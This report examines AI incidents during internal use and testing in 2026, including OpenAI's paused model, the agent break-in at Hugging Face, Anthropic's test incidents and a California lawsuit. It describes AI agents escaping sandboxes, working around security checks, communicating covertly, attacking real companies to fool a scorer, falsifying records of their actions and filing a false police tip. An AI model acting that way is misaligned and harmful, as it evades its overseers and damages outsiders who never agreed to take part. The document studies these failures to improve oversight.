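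## Does keeping a model inside the company solve the problem?

A model can affect the outside world long before its launch. Researchers test it, and employees use it to write code and run experiments, often giving it access to the company's own systems. Using a model inside the company that made it, before or without public release, is called internal deployment. It exposes fewer people to the model than a launch does, but staff may give the model wider permissions than a customer would, and few outsiders can notice when something goes wrong.

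### The model OpenAI paused

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, built to work alone for very long periods, had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. On 20 July OpenAI disclosed that this model had acted outside its limits during limited use by staff, in ways that existing tests had missed.

In one case, the model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only in the company's chat system, but the contest's rules called for entries on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model followed the contest's rules after spending an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to block outside access.

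The leak was harmless, but OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company quickly closed the entry, other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. Claude Opus 4.7 submitted one of the six while another company was testing the model.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check blocked it, the model worked around the check and told its user it was doing so. Safeguards that judged one action at a time were inadequate because each step could look acceptable by itself.

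OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it until the user has reviewed it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before, and it judged everything they missed to be low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop. It did no damage, partly by luck, because it timed out before it ran.

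The replay is weak evidence of how well the monitor would catch future failures, because OpenAI already knew about these cases when it designed the monitor. OpenAI also could not recreate the cases exactly, and the model did not always attempt the same thing twice. OpenAI did not publish the number of cases, but a small set would leave a lot of uncertainty even if future failures resembled past ones. For example, if the monitor had no serious misses in 30 cases, the rule of three implies that its true rate of serious misses could still be as high as about one in ten.

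OpenAI also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since it had restored access. Mowshowitz inferred that there had probably been some less serious cases. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not explained why its earlier safeguards caught the behaviour only afterwards, or how the new ones would catch behaviour nobody had anticipated.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff discovered that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The agents had been working on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but those mainly responsible ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so keeping that model from the public did not protect Hugging Face.

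The most detailed outside account of the agents' behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

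Many of these agents had impossible tasks because of errors in the test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. Agents rarely gave up on them, and some tried riskier approaches as they worked longer.

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. Investigators disagreed about this at first. OpenAI's first disclosure, on 21 July, described an attempt to steal the test's solutions (OpenAI, 2026). METR found that within hours of making contact, the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answer to any task. However, they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the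 attack could not have improved their scores.

The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. The agents were mostly trying to deceive the scorer rather than people, which is only partly reassuring because incident investigators rely on the same records.

Some agents described the attack as unethical in their reasoning and left. One hesitated because it had no permission to attack a real company, but continued when another agent told it to go ahead. In Vaid's earlier experiments, agents similarly appeared to treat the acceptance of a teammate's cheat as permission to cheat.

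The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran their own code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also accessed five customer datasets, Hugging Face said in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), and used accounts on four other online services.

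Keeping a dangerous model inside the company also keeps it close to the systems used to monitor it. OpenAI's own computers were affected too. Agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool, and gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI found no effect on customer data or its products.

### Eight weeks of warnings

Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know its agents had attacked Hugging Face until about a week afterwards. The first warnings had come much earlier. The table combines dates from her article, Axios and OpenAI.

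| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, but on-call staff decide that the test can continue |
| 5 July | After an outage caused by the agents, OpenAI opens a security incident; it later resumes testing |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
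| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face reaches its peak |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the break-in affected its data |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but the people who led the response on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack before OpenAI knew it was responsible. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

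The test also ran without many of the protections that OpenAI gives its customers. This was partly deliberate, because the company wanted to measure how well the models could hack without restrictions. It later found that using ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. OpenAI already monitored models' written reasoning during most internal coding work, but not during this test. It now requires such monitoring whenever models at least as capable as Sol use tools in training or tests.

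OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public in the same week as the attack, so customers had a better-protected version of the model than the one OpenAI was testing.

Nobody stopped the agents because safeguards were missing, but OpenAI traced part of the cause of their behavior to training. During one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed the systems around them, and some received rewards for answers they had obtained by cheating. OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in the hacking test.

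### Limits of the investigation

Three people from METR spent six days at OpenAI. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the earlier incidents in training or the later takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR said the text noted any removal that was important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

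Commenters on the forum LessWrong, under a copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, praised the investigators but objected to these terms. Some doubted that the report should be called independent. METR could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it and barred even its own researchers from using it. There were also too many transcripts for people to read, so METR relied heavily on AI, mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played a minor part in the attack. In one case, the AI's summary did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive.

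These limits do little to weaken METR's counts or its account of the motive, because both are based on the agents' own messages and transcripts. They matter more for whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, a question METR was not allowed to address.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. The complaint alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without adequate safeguards, and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). It seeks court-ordered changes, a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the state's law against unfair business practices, and any profits from the alleged violations.

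The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 public. Some of the others may have been trivial, and a company has no general duty to publish every failed experiment. But if the figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents until the state demanded information.

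OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit appeared to single out the company for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He also pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened.

Anthropic and Meta had disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests, but that does not refute the claim that OpenAI could have foreseen this attack. OpenAI itself wrote in August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". The court has not yet decided whether any of this broke the law.

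### Anthropic's tests

Anthropic's incidents had a different immediate cause, a configuration mistake. In four cases, Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests built by one of the company's partners. Claude had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but the mistake had connected it to the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the models compromised a real website and that a harmful software package ran on 15 systems.

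A model makes a more understandable error when it attacks a real company because it was told the company was simulated than when it recognises the target as real. But in August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributed the incidents to poor operational security and to two problems with the models' alignment.

Anthropic also had difficulty finding its own incidents. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. It missed a fourth, from January 2026, which was discovered only when staff were collecting material for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a second search of about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that an automated filter flagged and found no other cases as serious.

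Outside testers can also cause harm. The UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access during a hacking exercise, as was then its normal practice. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests.

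On 9 October Anthropic published a wider review, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a basic software flaw on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached restricted data and got around limits on one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considered these cases much less serious than the earlier break-ins and called their real-world impact minimal.

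In the best-known case, on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen webpages. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder, with a form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have information and recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the instructions banned logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions".

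Anthropic found the message in its logs on 28 September, 72 days later, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Anthropic told the police the following week. The police found that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead an investigation. They still called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". In a statement quoted in Associated Press' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they reminded technology companies that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families.

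Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, so keeping the model inside the company was not the issue. The danger came from a test that sent a model to real websites with no user who wanted anything done there and nobody watching closely. The monitoring Anthropic introduced in August would probably not have helped, because it was designed to detect models that escaped a test or gained internet access unexpectedly, and this test required internet access.

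Anthropic attributed most of the cases in its review to "persistence", meaning that when Claude could not complete a task, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI had described its long-running model in almost the same way. Anthropic is changing its training to reduce this tendency. It has also suspended live internet access for all internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

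### Limited use and its risks to outsiders

OpenAI sees the paused model as support for releasing models gradually. Its tests had missed the behaviour, a small group of employees encountered it, and the company could pause the model without taking a product away from anyone. If OpenAI had found the fault after a public launch, the model might already have been working for millions of people, many of whom would not have checked what it was doing. This is a good argument for a period of limited, closely monitored use before any launch.

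The Hugging Face attack shows what happens when internal use is neither well limited nor closely monitored. It also raises a more serious problem of consent than a public launch does. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no part in the tests that affected them, and neither could have protected itself by declining to use the model.

Hacking tests are especially risky because the tester removes safeguards and asks the model to attack as effectively as it can. One run may therefore be more dangerous than one public conversation, even though far fewer people are involved. This risk is a reason to treat a test as a kind of deployment, with its own monitoring, someone with the authority to stop it, and a plan for telling outsiders quickly if it affects them. Skipping the tests and launching the model would expose the public to the same tendencies with less warning.

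A model without internet access cannot file a false police tip, but it may also recognise more easily that it is being tested, and its developer will learn less about how it behaves on real websites. Developers could make these tests more realistic by having another model simulate websites and other tools, as OpenAI has done with coding sessions. They could reserve the real internet for low-risk tasks that they monitor live.

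Isolation also becomes less reliable as models improve. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but its agents escaped through flaws nobody had known about. The company delayed GPT-6 Astra partly to strengthen these defences. According to Boone's account of the California complaint, OpenAI reported in October that it had found internally deployed agents that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. If agents can do this, a period of internal use without reported problems is weaker evidence that a model is safe.

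### If the strongest models stay inside

These problems would matter more if companies stopped releasing their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers, mostly from leading AI companies and universities, in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly keep models with advanced coding or research abilities for their own use.

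The most common reason, given in 12 interviews, was that selling a model that speeds up AI research would also speed up rivals. Ten researchers mentioned limited computing power, since a company cannot use the same chips to serve customers and to run its own research. One suggested that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. Six mentioned security, including the risk that competitors would copy the model's abilities by training on its answers.

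Others thought companies could not delay release. The need for revenue and investment came up in ten interviews, and the possibility that governments would intervene came up in seven. A company could also keep a stronger model internal and sell a weaker one trained on its output.

The study cannot show how likely any of this is. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and those who accepted may have had unusually strong views on the subject. Only 20 people gave a clear answer to a narrower question about models that can meaningfully speed up AI research. Half of them expected companies to keep such models internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the government. The interviews also took place before the restricted releases and break-ins of 2026.

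Since then, companies have continued to sell very capable models, but the public has also learned of important ones it cannot use, such as the main model in the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, Altman said in August that OpenAI's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", but outsiders cannot check what he meant.

One participant in the study called purely internal use a big risk factor because "there's just less information". When a model is public, users can share its failures and researchers can test it. Developers also usually publish a system card at launch, so a model that never launches may never get one. Outsiders then depend on what the developer chooses to reveal, what a victim notices or what an investigator can demand. Hugging Face noticed in July, but the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them.

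Almost all the researchers in the study favoured some form of transparency, although they disagreed about whether governments should set firm limits. Anthropic has begun publishing reports on model behaviour between launches, but it decides what goes into them.

METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and wants the most serious ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers, to find their causes in training and deployment. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies. One LessWrong commenter wanted investigators to have the access and editorial independence of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested requiring this by law for incidents above a set severity.

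Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, thinks there may not be much time to arrange this. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".
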